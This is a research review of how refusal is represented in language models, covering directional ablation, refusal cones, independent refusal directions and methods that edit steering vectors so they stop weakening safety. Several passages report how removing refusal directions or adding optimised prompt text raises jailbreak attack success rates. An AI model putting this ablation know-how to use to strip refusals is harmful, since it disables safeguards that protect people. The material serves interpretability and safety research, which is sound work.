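Ong and colleagues made better forecasts by estimating how later layers transform a steering vector and then comparing the result with a direction that detects the other behaviour. For the tenth of side effects that this method predicted to be largest, it got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time. The plain cosine got the sign right 66% to 75% of the time on its own top tenth, a difference within the margin of error. The cosine is therefore somewhat useful for predicting whether a behaviour will increase or decrease, but poor at predicting by how much.

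A researcher could separate the effects on refusal that depend on the sign of v from those that don't by steering with v, with −v and with random directions that disturb neutral outputs as much as v does. Half the difference in attack success rate between v and −v is the effect that depends on sign, which is the one that the cosine between v and the refusal direction r̂ is most likely to predict. The average of the two rates, minus the unsteered rate, is the damage that occurs with either sign. If random directions do as much damage, the damage probably has little to do with the behaviour that v represents, and lowering the steering strength is likely to help more than removing the overlap with r̂.

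## Evidence that refusal occupies several dimensions

When a steering vector has no component along the refusal direction r̂ but still weakens refusal, one possible explanation is that refusal depends on other directions too. Estimates of the number of directions range from one to more than five. They differ partly because researchers measured different things: how many directions are enough to change refusal, how many the model uses, or how many account for the variation in its activations.

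### The case for a single direction

Arditi and colleagues found strong evidence for a single refusal direction, since removing one direction sharply reduced refusals in models of up to 72 billion parameters. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) tested whether using more directions improves control over refusal. They used 200 contrasts between harmful and harmless prompts to build subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. They call a behaviour t-dimensional if control improves up to t dimensions and then levels off, both when adding the directions and when removing them. For refusals of harmful requests, one dimension was enough in both cases.

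More than one direction may still control refusal. Wang and colleagues extracted directions by clustering the differences between harmful and harmless activations, by principal component analysis and by singular value decomposition. All three methods gave good control in the Qwen model, but principal component analysis did not in Llama. Principal component analysis first subtracts the average difference, which is the difference-in-means vector. Its success in Qwen suggests that the variation around that average also contains a direction that controls refusal.

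Joad and colleagues' results also support a single direction, although they argue against one in their title. Directions from one category of refusal transferred badly to others. Removing the direction for core safety refusals stopped only 2% to 14% of the refusals in a common test pool, depending on the model. But removing a single direction estimated from a mixture of all 11 categories stopped 70% to 87% of them, so poor transfer between categories doesn't show that removing refusal takes several directions. They also rebuilt each category's direction from a few sparse-autoencoder features, with average cosines of 0.85 to 0.97, and a small core of those features recurred across categories.

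A single direction explains refusal less well outside safety. Wang and colleagues instructed the models to refuse every request, including harmless ones, and couldn't reliably control these refusals even with a five-dimensional subspace. Removing that subspace had little effect in Llama, while in Qwen it changed refusals but also made the text incoherent. Removing the safety subspace did little to stop these refusals.

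Wang and colleagues conclude that general refusal has a more complex geometry. But they may have missed the relevant directions, because for general refusal they recorded activations at the end of a completed answer, when the model had already refused, rather than just before it responded.

### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger and colleagues found refusal directions by optimisation instead of by averaging activations. They require two properties of a refusal direction r:

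- Monotonic scaling: adding more of r to the activations steadily makes refusal more likely, and subtracting it makes refusal less likely.
- Surgical ablation: removing r makes the model answer harmful prompts that it used to refuse, but doesn't change its behaviour on harmless ones.

They turn these properties into a loss with three weighted terms,

L = λ₁ L_ablation + λ₂ L_addition + λ₃ L_retain.

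The ablation term is low when the model answers harmful prompts with r removed, and the addition term is low when it refuses harmless prompts with r added. The retain term penalises side effects by measuring the KL divergence between the model's outputs on harmless prompts with and without r. Gradient descent adjusts r while the model's weights stay fixed.

The tests covered seven Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 chat models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Removing the optimised direction gave an average attack success rate of 72%, the same as removing the difference-in-means direction. However, its average loss on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, was 40% smaller. The difference-in-means direction therefore isn't the only one whose removal suppresses refusal, or the one whose removal has the fewest side effects.

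To look for several directions at once, they optimised a set of N orthogonal unit vectors b₁ to b_N so that every combination

r = s₁b₁ + … + s_N b_N, with every sᵢ ≥ 0 and not all zero,

controls refusal. These combinations form a refusal cone. The coefficients can't be negative because b₁ − b₂ would add one refusal direction and subtract another, and the effects could cancel. A five-dimensional cone is therefore a weaker finding than a five-dimensional subspace in which every direction works.

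Wollschläger and colleagues report cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. They tested each cone by drawing 256 directions from it and removing each in turn. As they added dimensions, the least effective directions became much less effective. This happened faster in smaller Qwen models than in larger ones, and performance in Gemma 2 2B declined markedly at five dimensions. They suggest that wider models can hold more distinct refusal directions, since the residual stream has 1,536 dimensions in the smallest Qwen model and 5,120 in the largest. Width alone is a weak explanation, though, because even 1,536 dimensions can hold far more than five orthogonal directions.

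The least effective sampled directions are more informative than typical ones, because most directions in a cone point roughly the same way. Two random directions from a five-dimensional cone have an average cosine of 0.70, and a random direction has an average cosine of 0.84 with the cone's central axis. Most sampled directions could therefore affect refusal even if only the central axis mattered.

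A simple model shows how far this goes. Suppose later layers read refusal along a single direction g, and harmful prompts produce a signal of size a along it. Place N orthogonal basis vectors evenly around g, so that each has a cosine of 1/√N with it. Every direction in the cone then has a positive cosine with g, so adding it will increase refusal. Removing a direction with cosine c to g leaves a signal of

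a(1 − c²).

This is zero for the central axis. For a basis vector, it is half the original signal in two dimensions and 80% in five. Directions at the edge of the cone would therefore become less effective as N grew, much as Wollschläger and colleagues observed, even though refusal depended on only one direction. This one-direction account would also explain why they found it easier to cause refusals than to stop them, and why nearly all directions in high-dimensional cones remained good at causing refusals.

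There is also evidence that the directions differ in more than strength. In Gemma 2 2B, drawing a few directions from a four-dimensional cone and keeping the most effective one for each prompt worked better than generating the same number of random answers with one optimised direction. This suggests that different directions work best on different prompts, although the advantage disappeared with many draws, when random variation in the answers dominated.

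### Why orthogonal directions can still affect each other

If r and v are orthogonal unit vectors, removing v from an activation h leaves the component along r unchanged:

r · (h − (v · h)v) = r · h − (v · h)(r · v) = r · h.

However, later layers are nonlinear, so removing v can still change the activations along r. To test this, Wollschläger and colleagues optimised a refusal direction orthogonal to the difference-in-means direction. They removed each direction in turn and tracked how strongly the other appeared in the activations for 128 harmful prompts. Removing either direction weakened the other in later layers.

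They therefore propose a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions r and v are representationally independent if, at every layer under study,

cos(h, r) = cos(h after removing v, r) and cos(h, v) = cos(h after removing r, v).

Because v is removed at every layer, the criterion also includes any indirect effects of earlier removals. It uses cosines, so it is also slightly sensitive to changes in the length of h. If removing v reduces the squared length of h by 4%, the cosine between h and a direction r orthogonal to v rises by about 2%, even though the component of h along r stays the same.

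To find such directions, they added a penalty on the squared changes in these cosines. They applied it only to the first 90% of layers, because applying it near the output constrained the model's text too much. They then searched for five directions one after another, each independent of the difference-in-means direction and of the earlier ones. The results varied a lot between runs, so they trained five candidates for each direction and kept the best. Later directions were less effective than earlier ones, but clearly more effective than random vectors.

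In Gemma 2 2B, the attack success rate rose with each additional independent direction removed. Once four were removed, it exceeded the rate from removing the difference-in-means direction. Removing several difference-in-means directions from different layers produced no such gain, so the improvement didn't come just from removing more directions.

Wollschläger and colleagues take this as evidence of several distinct mechanisms. The simple model with one readout direction g would also show a cumulative effect, because each basis vector removes another part of the same signal. But if g were the difference-in-means direction, removing those parts would weaken the signal along it, which the independence criterion rules out. Refusal therefore seems to depend on something besides the difference-in-means direction, at least in this model. That could be several mechanisms, or one direction that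 difference-in-means estimates poorly.

### Directions a model learns in safety training

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, studied how activations change when a model learns to refuse jailbreak prompts. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and, at each layer, fitted a linear map Wx + b from the activations before training to those after it. The matrix W − I, where I is the identity matrix, describes how the change depends on the original activation. Its singular vectors are orthogonal directions, and its singular values σᵢ measure their contributions to the change. The effective rank is the smallest k for which

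(σ₁² + … + σ_k²) / Σσᵢ² ≥ τ,

where τ is a chosen share of the total.

With supervised fine-tuning, the effective rank was 1 in the first ten layers, peaked at around layer 20 and fell back to 1 in the last layer. With direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, the rank kept rising. Pan and colleagues attribute the difference to the more varied outputs under preference optimisation. Their appendix describes the supervised task as labelling prompts safe or unsafe, so one dimension would plausibly be enough at the output.

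The leading component predicted refusal well in later layers, and removing it at layer 25 eliminated the refusals the model had learned in fine-tuning. Smaller components responded to features of particular jailbreaks, such as a hypothetical setting or role-play. Removing one of them at layer 14 stopped the model from refusing one type of jailbreak but left its refusals of other types intact.

Suppressing most of the smaller components while leaving the leading ones unchanged also reduced refusals. This suggests that several directions detect features of a prompt and feed into a main direction that largely determines whether the model refuses. A single direction could then control most refusals even though several contribute to them.

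Pan and colleagues also searched the first 100 components at each layer for the one that best predicted refusal. That component was nearly as accurate as a trained linear classifier, although the two directions had almost no cosine overlap. Its accuracy is somewhat inflated because it was chosen as the best of 100.

The effective rank measures only what changed in this fine-tuning, so it excludes directions the model already used to recognise harmful content. Pan and colleagues expect the rank to rise with more varied training data.

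### When one direction isn't enough

A faster method finds refusal directions with a classifier instead of by optimising the model's answers. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, uses a recursive feature machine, a nonlinear classifier that learns which directions best separate harmful from harmless activations. At each step, the method calculates the gradient of the classifier's output f at every example and averages the products

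M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ.

The leading eigenvectors of M are the directions along which the output changes fastest. The classifier uses M to measure distances in the next step, and the process repeats. The process takes seconds on a laptop, whereas optimising a cone takes hours.

Winninger removed one, three and five of these directions from several Qwen models, giving less weight to the later ones. The table compares the attack success rates with those from removing the difference-in-means direction.

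| Model | No removal | Difference-in-means | 1 direction | 3 directions | 5 directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% | 65% | 77% | 75% | 96% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20% | 80% | 73% | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen3 4B | 2% | 51% | 52% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 7% | 20% | 62% | 73% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0% | 6% | 6% | 17% | 19% |

One direction clearly wasn't enough in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and even five had little effect in the 14-billion-parameter model. Refusal may have more dimensions in the larger model, or the method may have missed the important ones. The larger model also lost accuracy on a general knowledge test, which Winninger couldn't explain.

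Winninger suggests that larger models encode refusal in more dimensions. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Wollschläger and colleagues got an attack success rate of 76% in Qwen2.5 14B by removing only the difference-in-means direction. The Qwen3 models also reason at length before answering, which might make refusal harder to remove. The two studies used different prompts and judges, and Winninger compressed the models' weights to four bits. Winninger's two automated judges of refusal agreed on only 84% of answers.

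The later directions don't have both properties that Wollschläger and colleagues require. Steering Qwen3 8B along the first direction caused refusals of harmless requests. The second caused some refusals but soon made the text incoherent, and the third to fifth caused few or none. Removing the directions also worked much less well when Winninger left out the first. The later directions seem to help maintain refusal but seem unable to cause it on their own.

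Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) asked which parts of a model produce the refusal signal in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router in each layer sends every token to a few of the layer's many feed-forward networks, called experts. Subtracting a refusal direction computed from a whole layer gave attack success rates of 66% to 94% in three such models. A direction from a single expert achieved 78% of that effect on average when the search for it covered different layers, but only 54% at the layer and token position of the original direction.

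At that fixed position, the expert whose direction was most similar to the layer's was also the most effective in only one of nine combinations of model and system prompt.

Experts that the router chose more often for harmful prompts were significantly better sources of steering directions than randomly chosen experts in only one of the three models. The experts at the fixed position recovered about half of the full effect on average when the system prompt contained safety instructions, compared with 76% without a system prompt. Marbut and colleagues suggest that attention contributes more to refusal when it comes from such instructions.

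The study doesn't estimate how many dimensions refusal occupies. Many experts in many layers could write to the same refusal direction, so a signal spread over many components can still be one-dimensional.

### Does the model use the directions that optimisation finds?

Gradient descent can adjust thousands of coordinates, so it might find directions that change refusal when someone intervenes on them but play no part in the model's ordinary refusals. Wollschläger and colleagues tested their directions on a separate set of harmful requests, which shows that the effect generalises to new prompts but not that the model normally uses those directions.

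Removing a direction is a better test than adding one. If an activation has no component along r, removing r does nothing, so the model's activations must have a component along any direction whose removal changes refusal. But such a direction might not distinguish harmful from harmless prompts. If r · h has the same value c for every prompt, removing r is equivalent to adding the constant vector −c r, which could disturb refusal in the same way as ordinary steering.

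The orthogonal direction in the independence experiment raises this problem. A direction orthogonal to the difference-in-means has the same average component on harmful and harmless prompts at the layer and token where the researchers computed that difference. Its effect must come from other layers or tokens, from differences between individual prompts, or from a component that is the same for all prompts. A researcher could test for the last of these by setting each prompt's component to the average for harmless prompts instead of zero. If the component was already the same for all prompts, this would change nothing, and refusals should continue.

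Removing random directions is a useful but limited control. Winninger removed up to ten from the two largest Qwen3 models and refusal rates didn't change, so removing just any few directions doesn't weaken refusal in those models. In the smallest Qwen3 model, the attack success rate rose from 22% to 45%, so refusal there was fragile enough for almost any edit to weaken it. Ten random directions also account for only about 0.2% of an activation's squared length on average at width 4,096. As with the edited steering vectors, a fairer control would use random directions that remove as much as the optimised ones do.

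Wollschläger and colleagues also tested whether they could affect one of the independent directions by changing only the prompt. They searched for text that, when added to a harmful request, would encourage the model to answer and suppress the first independent direction. The text greatly reduced the direction's presence in the activations, and the model answered 36% of the requests, about the same share as when they removed the direction directly.

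This is the best evidence against the idea that optimisation finds only directions that inputs never reach. However, it covers only one direction and uses an optimised input rather than an ordinary prompt. The search also rewarded compliance directly, so the model might have answered for other reasons while the direction happened to weaken.

The objection applies less to the evidence from Pan and colleagues, because their directions come from changes that training made to the model, not from a search for directions whose removal produces harmful answers. Their results make it likely that models use several directions to decide whether to refuse, but not that every direction in an optimised cone is one of them.

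### What the estimates count

Some studies count dimensions without intervening on the model. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) counts the principal components needed to explain 80% of the variance in activations. Refusals of harmless requests needed substantially more components than refusals of harmful ones, and the gap persisted throughout the middle layers. This may reflect a more complex refusal mechanism, or the harmless prompts may have covered more varied subjects.

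| Study | What it counts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Dimensions sufficient for both causing and stopping refusals | 1 for harmful requests, more than 5 for general refusal |
| Wollschläger and colleagues, cones | Orthogonal directions whose non-negative combinations control refusal | Up to 5 |
| Wollschläger and colleagues, independence | Working directions that barely affect one another's presence | 5 besides the difference-in-means, with declining effects |
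| Winninger | Directions whose removal stops most refusals | 1 in the smaller models, at least 3 in Qwen3 8B, more than 5 in Qwen3 14B |
| Pan and colleagues | Components that explain the change from safety training | 1 in early layers with supervised training, more in later ones |
| *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* | Principal components that explain 80% of the variance | More for false refusals than for harmful requests |

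These numbers could all be right. Suppose a single direction controls whether a model refuses, but the harmful prompts cover 20 subjects that each shift the activations differently. Explaining the variance in those activations might then take 20 directions.

The number of directions needed to cause or stop refusal also depends on how they work together. Suppose a model has five refusal mechanisms, each with its own direction. If any one of them can trigger refusal, adding one direction will cause a refusal, but stopping refusals means removing all five. If refusal requires all five mechanisms at once, removing one direction will stop it, but causing it may require adding all five. Tests that add directions and tests that remove them are therefore both needed, and a result of 1 on either doesn't show that the model uses only one direction.

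The number may also depend on how a model learned to refuse. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, traces low-dimensional refusal partly to training answers that begin with the same words. For a training answer that begins with token t, the gradient at the last layer is

Wp − w_t,

where w_t is the token's output direction and Wp is the average of all output directions, weighted by the model's current predictions. If every refusal begins with the same token, every gradient contains the same term −w_t, so training pushes the activations for very different harmful prompts in a common direction.

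Labunets measures this concentration by the stable rank, which is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest of those squares. For the matrix of first-token targets, it equals 1/f, where f is the share of refusals that begin with the most common token. The stable rank is 1 if all refusals begin with the same token, and 10 if they are split equally among ten tokens. The model's predictions and later computation can change this value, so it isn't an estimate of refusal's dimension.

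In a chat model with one billion parameters, Labunets found that the gradients and activation changes had higher stable ranks when openings were more varied. Removing a single difference-in-means direction was also less effective at stopping refusals in those cases. If the same holds in larger models, controlling refusal could require different numbers of directions in two models that refuse the same requests equally often.

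## Removing the safety-relevant part of a steering vector

If refusal occupies several dimensions, removing one refusal direction from a steering vector may leave much of the vector's safety effect in place, as it did for Li and colleagues. A researcher could instead remove several known refusal directions, or search for the direction responsible for a particular vector's safety effect. Li and Kasneci took the second approach and brought attack success rates to near or below those of the unsteered model. To judge what they isolated, we need to know how much of a vector lies along several directions by chance.

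### Chance overlap with a refusal subspace

Suppose k orthogonal refusal directions b₁ to b_k span a subspace, and v̂ is a random unit vector in d dimensions. The part of v̂ inside the subspace has squared length

u = (v̂ · b₁)² + … + (v̂ · b_k)².

*An exponential improvement for Ramsey lower bounds* (2025), a mathematics paper that needs the same quantity, derives its distribution from normal variables. A list of d independent standard normal numbers, divided by its length, is a uniformly random direction. Rotate the space so that the subspace contains the first k axes, and let X be the sum of the first k squares and Y the sum of the rest. Then

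u = X / (X + Y),

where X and Y are independent chi-squared variables with k and d − k degrees of freedom. A ratio of this form follows a Beta distribution, in this case Beta(k/2, (d − k)/2), whose mean is k/d. *The hedgehog uniquely minimises every $p$-energy* (2026) proves the same law for a fixed vector and a random subspace, so it doesn't matter which of the two is random.

The typical length of the projection is √(k/d). At width 4,096, this gives the following values.

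| Number of directions, k | Average share of squared length | Typical projection | 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 0.016 | 0.031 |
| 2 | 0.05% | 0.022 | 0.038 |
| 5 | 0.12% | 0.035 | 0.052 |
| 20 | 0.49% | 0.070 | 0.088 |

A projection of 0.05 onto a five-dimensional subspace is therefore unremarkable, although a cosine of 0.05 with a single direction is more than three standard deviations from zero. If activations vary more in some directions than in others, the average share is the fraction of activation variance that lies in the subspace, which can be much larger than k/d.

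A steering vector with zero cosine with one refusal direction can still overlap with the others. If v̂ is orthogonal to b₁ but otherwise random, its typical projection onto the other four directions is √(4/4,095), or 0.031, compared with 0.035 onto all five for a fully random vector. In the worst case, a vector orthogonal to b₁ lies entirely within the span of the other four.

Goldman-Wetzler (2024), in *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors*, reports more than 800 mutually orthogonal vectors that had very similar effects on an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, making it write code. The squared cosines between any one direction and 800 orthogonal vectors add up to at most 1, so the RMS of the cosines is at most 1/√800, or about 0.035. Most of these vectors must therefore be nearly orthogonal to whichever "write code" direction someone identified first.

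### Choosing directions after seeing the data

The Beta distribution applies only if the researcher chose the subspace without looking at v̂. The average of nine unrelated, mutually orthogonal steering vectors of equal length has a cosine of 1/√9, or 0.33, with each of them. At width 4,096, that is 21 standard deviations from zero, but the overlap comes entirely from the averaging.

Picking directions from a list has a similar effect. If someone starts with 100 orthogonal candidates and keeps the five that overlap most with a random vector, the typical projection rises from 0.035 to about 0.08.

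A suitable null model has to repeat how the directions were selected as well as the final comparison. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends rerunning the whole method on models with randomised weights or on data with shuffled labels. For a learned safety direction, a researcher could shuffle which prompts count as harmful, learn a new direction each time, and measure the overlap again. The researcher could also choose the directions using some steering vectors and test them on others.

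### How Li and Kasneci learn a direction

Li and Kasneci call their method Constrained Ablation for Safe Steering, or CAST. It learns a separate unit vector q̂ for each steering vector v and removes the component along it:

v′ = v − (q̂ · v) q̂.

It then stretches v′ back to the original length of v. The search starts from a random q̂ and adjusts it by gradient descent, without changing the model's weights. It has three objectives:

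- Safety: on harmful prompts, steering should not make refusal words less likely than they are in the unsteered model.
- Effect: on prompts that bring out the intended behaviour, the edited vector should produce nearly the same outputs as the original vector.
- False refusals: on harmless prompts, the edited vector should not make refusal words more likely than they are in the unsteered model.

To measure refusal, they use only the part of the KL divergence that comes from a short list R of tokens such as "sorry" and "cannot":

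D_R(p ‖ s) = Σ p(t) log [p(t)/s(t)], summed over tokens t in R,

where p is the unsteered model's distribution and s the steered model's. They average this over the first four tokens of the answer, where refusals usually show.

Unlike a full KL divergence, D_R can be negative. Suppose the unsteered model gives the only refusal token a probability of 0.6. D_R is 0.42 if steering lowers this probability to 0.3, and −0.24 if steering raises it to 0.9. Minimising D_R therefore favours vectors that make the model refuse more than it did before steering, as Li and Kasneci acknowledge.

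They treat safety as the quantity to minimise and the other two objectives as limits, which gives the problem

minimise over q̂, maximise over λ₁, λ₂ ≥ 0: L_safety + λ₁(L_effect − ε) + λ₂L_false.

Here ε is the maximum permitted change in the intended effect, and no increase in false refusals is permitted. Each weight (λ₁ or λ₂) rises while the edited vector exceeds the corresponding limit and falls when the vector is well within that limit.

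The training data included 1,844 harmful prompts, alone or inside one of three jailbreak templates, and 1,000 harmless prompts that look harmful. Li and Kasneci trained with small positive and negative multipliers, because the model's response is roughly proportional to the multiplier when the multiplier is small. They tested vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness on separate harmful requests. The seven test conditions were the request alone, the three templates and three automated attacks not used in training. The table shows average attack success rates at a multiplier of 1.

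| Model | No steering | Steering | Standard refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

Removing the learned direction worked far better than removing the standard one in all three models. On average, the intended effect of the edited vectors was 105% of the original in Qwen 7B, 113% in Llama and 88% in Qwen 14B.

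The method also helped with a vector for conciseness, which has no obvious connection to refusal. In Qwen 7B, that vector raised the average attack success rate by 8.0 points. After the edit, the rate was 12.3 points below the unsteered baseline, and the answers stayed about as short.

Some failures are larger than the averages indicate. At a multiplier of 1.5, the corrigibility vector raised Llama's attack success rate under prefix injection by 47.2 points. The edit removed most of this increase but left the rate 12.5 points above the baseline.

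### How similar the learned directions are

Within each model, Li and Kasneci compared the directions they had learned for the three behaviours. The pairwise cosines ranged from 0.24 to 0.84. The directions for corrigibility and self-awareness were the most similar, and the one for power-seeking was usually the most distinct.

Even 0.24 is more than 14 standard deviations from zero under the isotropic null, but the directions were learned from the same harmful and harmless prompts with the same safety loss. Each q̂ must also have a component along its own steering vector, or removing it would do nothing. Similar steering vectors will therefore tend to produce similar learned directions. Repeating the search for a single behaviour from several random starting points would show how similar its learned directions are to each other.

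Li and Kasneci don't report the cosine between any learned direction and the standard refusal direction. In Qwen 7B, the edits performed so differently that the two directions can't be almost identical, but they could still overlap considerably. The results therefore don't show whether the search found a better estimate of the refusal direction or something else.

Testing on a new behaviour avoids part of the selection problem. Li and Kasneci averaged Qwen 7B's three learned directions and removed the average from a sycophancy vector that had not been used to learn them. Steering with the original vector raised the attack success rate by 10.6 points. Removing the average direction cut the increase to 4.7 points, a 56% reduction. Removing a direction learned specifically for sycophancy instead brought the rate to 5.5 points below the baseline.

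This is reasonable evidence that different steering vectors weaken safety in partly the same way. It is weaker evidence that the modified vector keeps its intended effect, because the original vector raised the sycophancy score by only 0.05 on a ten-point scale.

### Removing one direction can change almost everything

Learning one direction to remove sounds like a small edit, but it gives the search nearly as much freedom as learning a completely new vector. Let t̂ be any unit vector less than 90 degrees from v̂. Choose q̂ in proportion to

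v̂ − (v̂ · t̂) t̂.

Removing this direction from v̂ leaves (v̂ · t̂) t̂, and rescaling turns that into t̂. The method can therefore reach any vector of the original length that has a positive dot product with v. Its success shows that at least one of these vectors has a similar effect and does less harm to safety. That is useful in practice, but it doesn't show that the original vector contained a distinct safety-related part.

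The same argument applies to a test of whether removing more directions helps. In Qwen 7B, Li and Kasneci removed subspaces of one, two, four and eight dimensions from the power-seeking vector, and the attack success rate ended 6.8, 8.7, 6.8 and 6.0 points below the baseline, respectively. They conclude that one dimension is enough. But removing one suitable direction can always give the same result as removing a larger subspace, because any nonzero vector that remains is less than 90 degrees from the original. The differences between the four versions must come from how the search proceeded, so they are not evidence of how many dimensions the safety-related part has.

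*OPIUM* (Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues, 2026) optimises the whole vector, keeping only its length fixed. It trains the vector so that activations a few layers later match those produced by the original steering vector on prompts that call for the intended behaviour, and those of the unsteered model on harmful prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the edited corrigibility vector gave an attack success rate of 16.9%, compared with 25.6% without steering. *OPIUM*'s loss doesn't favour extra refusal, so Li and Kasneci's choice of loss can't be the only reason edited vectors reduce attack success below the unsteered rate.

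### Removing harm or adding refusal

An edit can add refusal even if the original vector has no component along the refusal direction. Write the learned direction as q̂ = c v̂ + √(1 − c²) w, where c is its cosine with v̂ and w is a unit vector orthogonal to v̂. After removal and rescaling, the edited vector is

√(1 − c²) v̂ − c w.

If w points directly away from refusal, −w points towards it. With c = 0.1, the edited vector has a cosine of 0.995 with the original but now has a cosine of 0.1 with the refusal direction. Li and colleagues found overlaps of about this size in ordinary steering vectors.

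One way to look for this is to compare multipliers of +1 and −1, which separates the part of the effect that reverses with the sign from the part that doesn't. The table averages Li and Kasneci's results over the three behaviours and seven test conditions. Values are changes in attack success rate from the unsteered baseline, in percentage points.

| Model and vector | Multiplier +1 | Multiplier −1 | Part that reverses | Part that keeps its sign |
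|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, original | +10.5 | −7.6 | 9.1 | +1.4 |
| Qwen 7B, edited | −8.8 | −15.3 | 3.2 | −12.0 |
| Qwen 14B, original | +17.9 | −5.0 | 11.5 | +6.4 |
| Qwen 14B, edited | −1.4 | −7.4 | 3.0 | −4.4 |
| Llama 8B, original | +11.0 | +3.4 | 3.8 | +7.2 |
| Llama 8B, edited | +0.7 | −0.8 | 0.7 | 0.0 |

If the edit only removed the vector's effect on safety, every value for the edited vectors would be zero. Llama's values are very close to zero. In Qwen 7B, the part that reverses shrank by about two thirds, but the edit also introduced a protective effect of 12 points that the original vector didn't have.

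A new component along the refusal direction can't explain the protective effect by itself, because for small steps the component's effect would reverse when the steering sign flips. The protective effect must therefore involve the model's nonlinear response. Li and Kasneci trained on both signs with a loss that favours extra refusal, so it isn't surprising that the search found such vectors.

The edited vectors may make jailbreaks less effective without making the model better at recognising harmful requests. Qwen 7B answered only 2.4% of harmful requests without a jailbreak, so nearly all the improvement was on jailbroken requests. False refusals of ordinary and borderline requests rose by at most 3.2 points in any model, so the edited vectors didn't make the models refuse indiscriminately. Putting harmless requests inside the same jailbreak templates would show whether the Qwen models had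 started to refuse anything that looked like an attack.

### A control for the edit

Li and Kasneci don't report a control that removes a random component of equal size. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used a similar control in *Amnesic Probing*, where they removed grammatical information from BERT, an early language model. Removing the directions that encoded detailed parts of speech cut BERT's accuracy at predicting words from 94% to 12%. Removing the same number of random directions cut it to 56%, so they attributed the additional loss to the grammatical information.

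Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment and got a different result. The original method, which removed hundreds of directions, cut accuracy to 15%, but random removal cut it to 5%, so the targeted removal no longer provided evidence that the model used the information. A more precise method removed 45 directions based on differences between averages and cut accuracy to 65%. Removing 45 random directions barely changed accuracy, which showed that this drop was a specific effect and not general damage.

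As with the ablation by Li and colleagues, a fair control for a steering vector uses a random direction that has the same cosine c with v̂ as the learned direction. This replaces w in the formula for the edited vector with a random unit vector orthogonal to v̂. The control then rotates the steering vector by the same angle as the original edit, but in a random direction.

A researcher would repeat this with many random vectors and measure attack success and the intended effect at both signs. If the random rotations also brought Qwen 7B below its baseline, the improvement would have little to do with the learned direction. If attack success stayed elevated, the improvement would be specific to the learned direction. Since the search tried many directions before selecting q̂, the comparison should also include directions learned from shuffled labels.

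Steering with the removed component alone would be another useful test. If that component weakens safety without contributing to the behaviour, it should raise the attack success rate without producing the behaviour. The test has to account for length, as *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) shows for a method that removes the part of a steering vector that disrupts attention. At its original length, the removed part produced little of the intended effect but 63% of the loss in general performance. When scaled up to the length of the kept part, it steered about as well but did far more damage, so part of the apparent separation between the intended effect and the damage came from the removed part being short.

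### What isolating a safety representation would require

Finding an edit that works is easier than isolating the representation that makes a model safe. Isolation would require at least geometric separation, meaning that researchers fix a set of safety directions in advance and show that steering vectors for unrelated behaviours can avoid them without losing their effect. CAST doesn't meet this requirement, because it chooses a new direction for each vector. It does meet the weaker requirement of finding an edit that works, since it removes most of the vectors' harm to safety and keeps most of their intended effect.

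The edit removed most of the harm to safety with little loss of the steering effect, but pushing refusal higher interfered with the intended behaviour. With the strictest limit on changes to the power-seeking effect in Qwen 14B, the edit lowered the attack success rate by 12.6 points and kept 93% of the effect. Relaxing the limit tenfold lowered the rate by only 1.3 more points but left 40% of the effect. For corrigibility in Llama, removing the limits on both the effect and false refusals raised false refusals by 50 points.

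The separation should also last through later layers, which is the idea behind representational independence. To test this, a researcher could run harmful prompts with and without the edited vector and compare the activations along several refusal directions at every later layer. Li and Kasneci judged their edits by the model's outputs, so they leave open whether the separation lasts.

Aravindan and colleagues used activations from a later layer as a training target. For Qwen's corrigibility vector, matching activations six layers after the steering layer brought the attack success rate 2.1 points below the baseline, while matching the final layer left it 5.4 points above. Success therefore depends on which layer the method matches, and they have no principled way to choose it.

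The evidence is strongest for transfer to new prompts. Li and Kasneci's edits worked on harmful requests and automated attacks that they hadn't used in training, and at multipliers three to six times larger. In Qwen 14B at a multiplier of 1.5, the original vectors raised one attack's success rate by 47.7 points, while the edited vectors raised it by 1.4.

The learned directions work less well on new steering vectors. The average of three of them removed only about half of the loss of safety caused by the sycophancy vector. If all behaviours shared a single safety direction, the average should have removed more, unless it was a poor estimate of that direction. For now, each new vector needs its own search, which takes about 90 minutes on one high-end GPU for the two smaller models.
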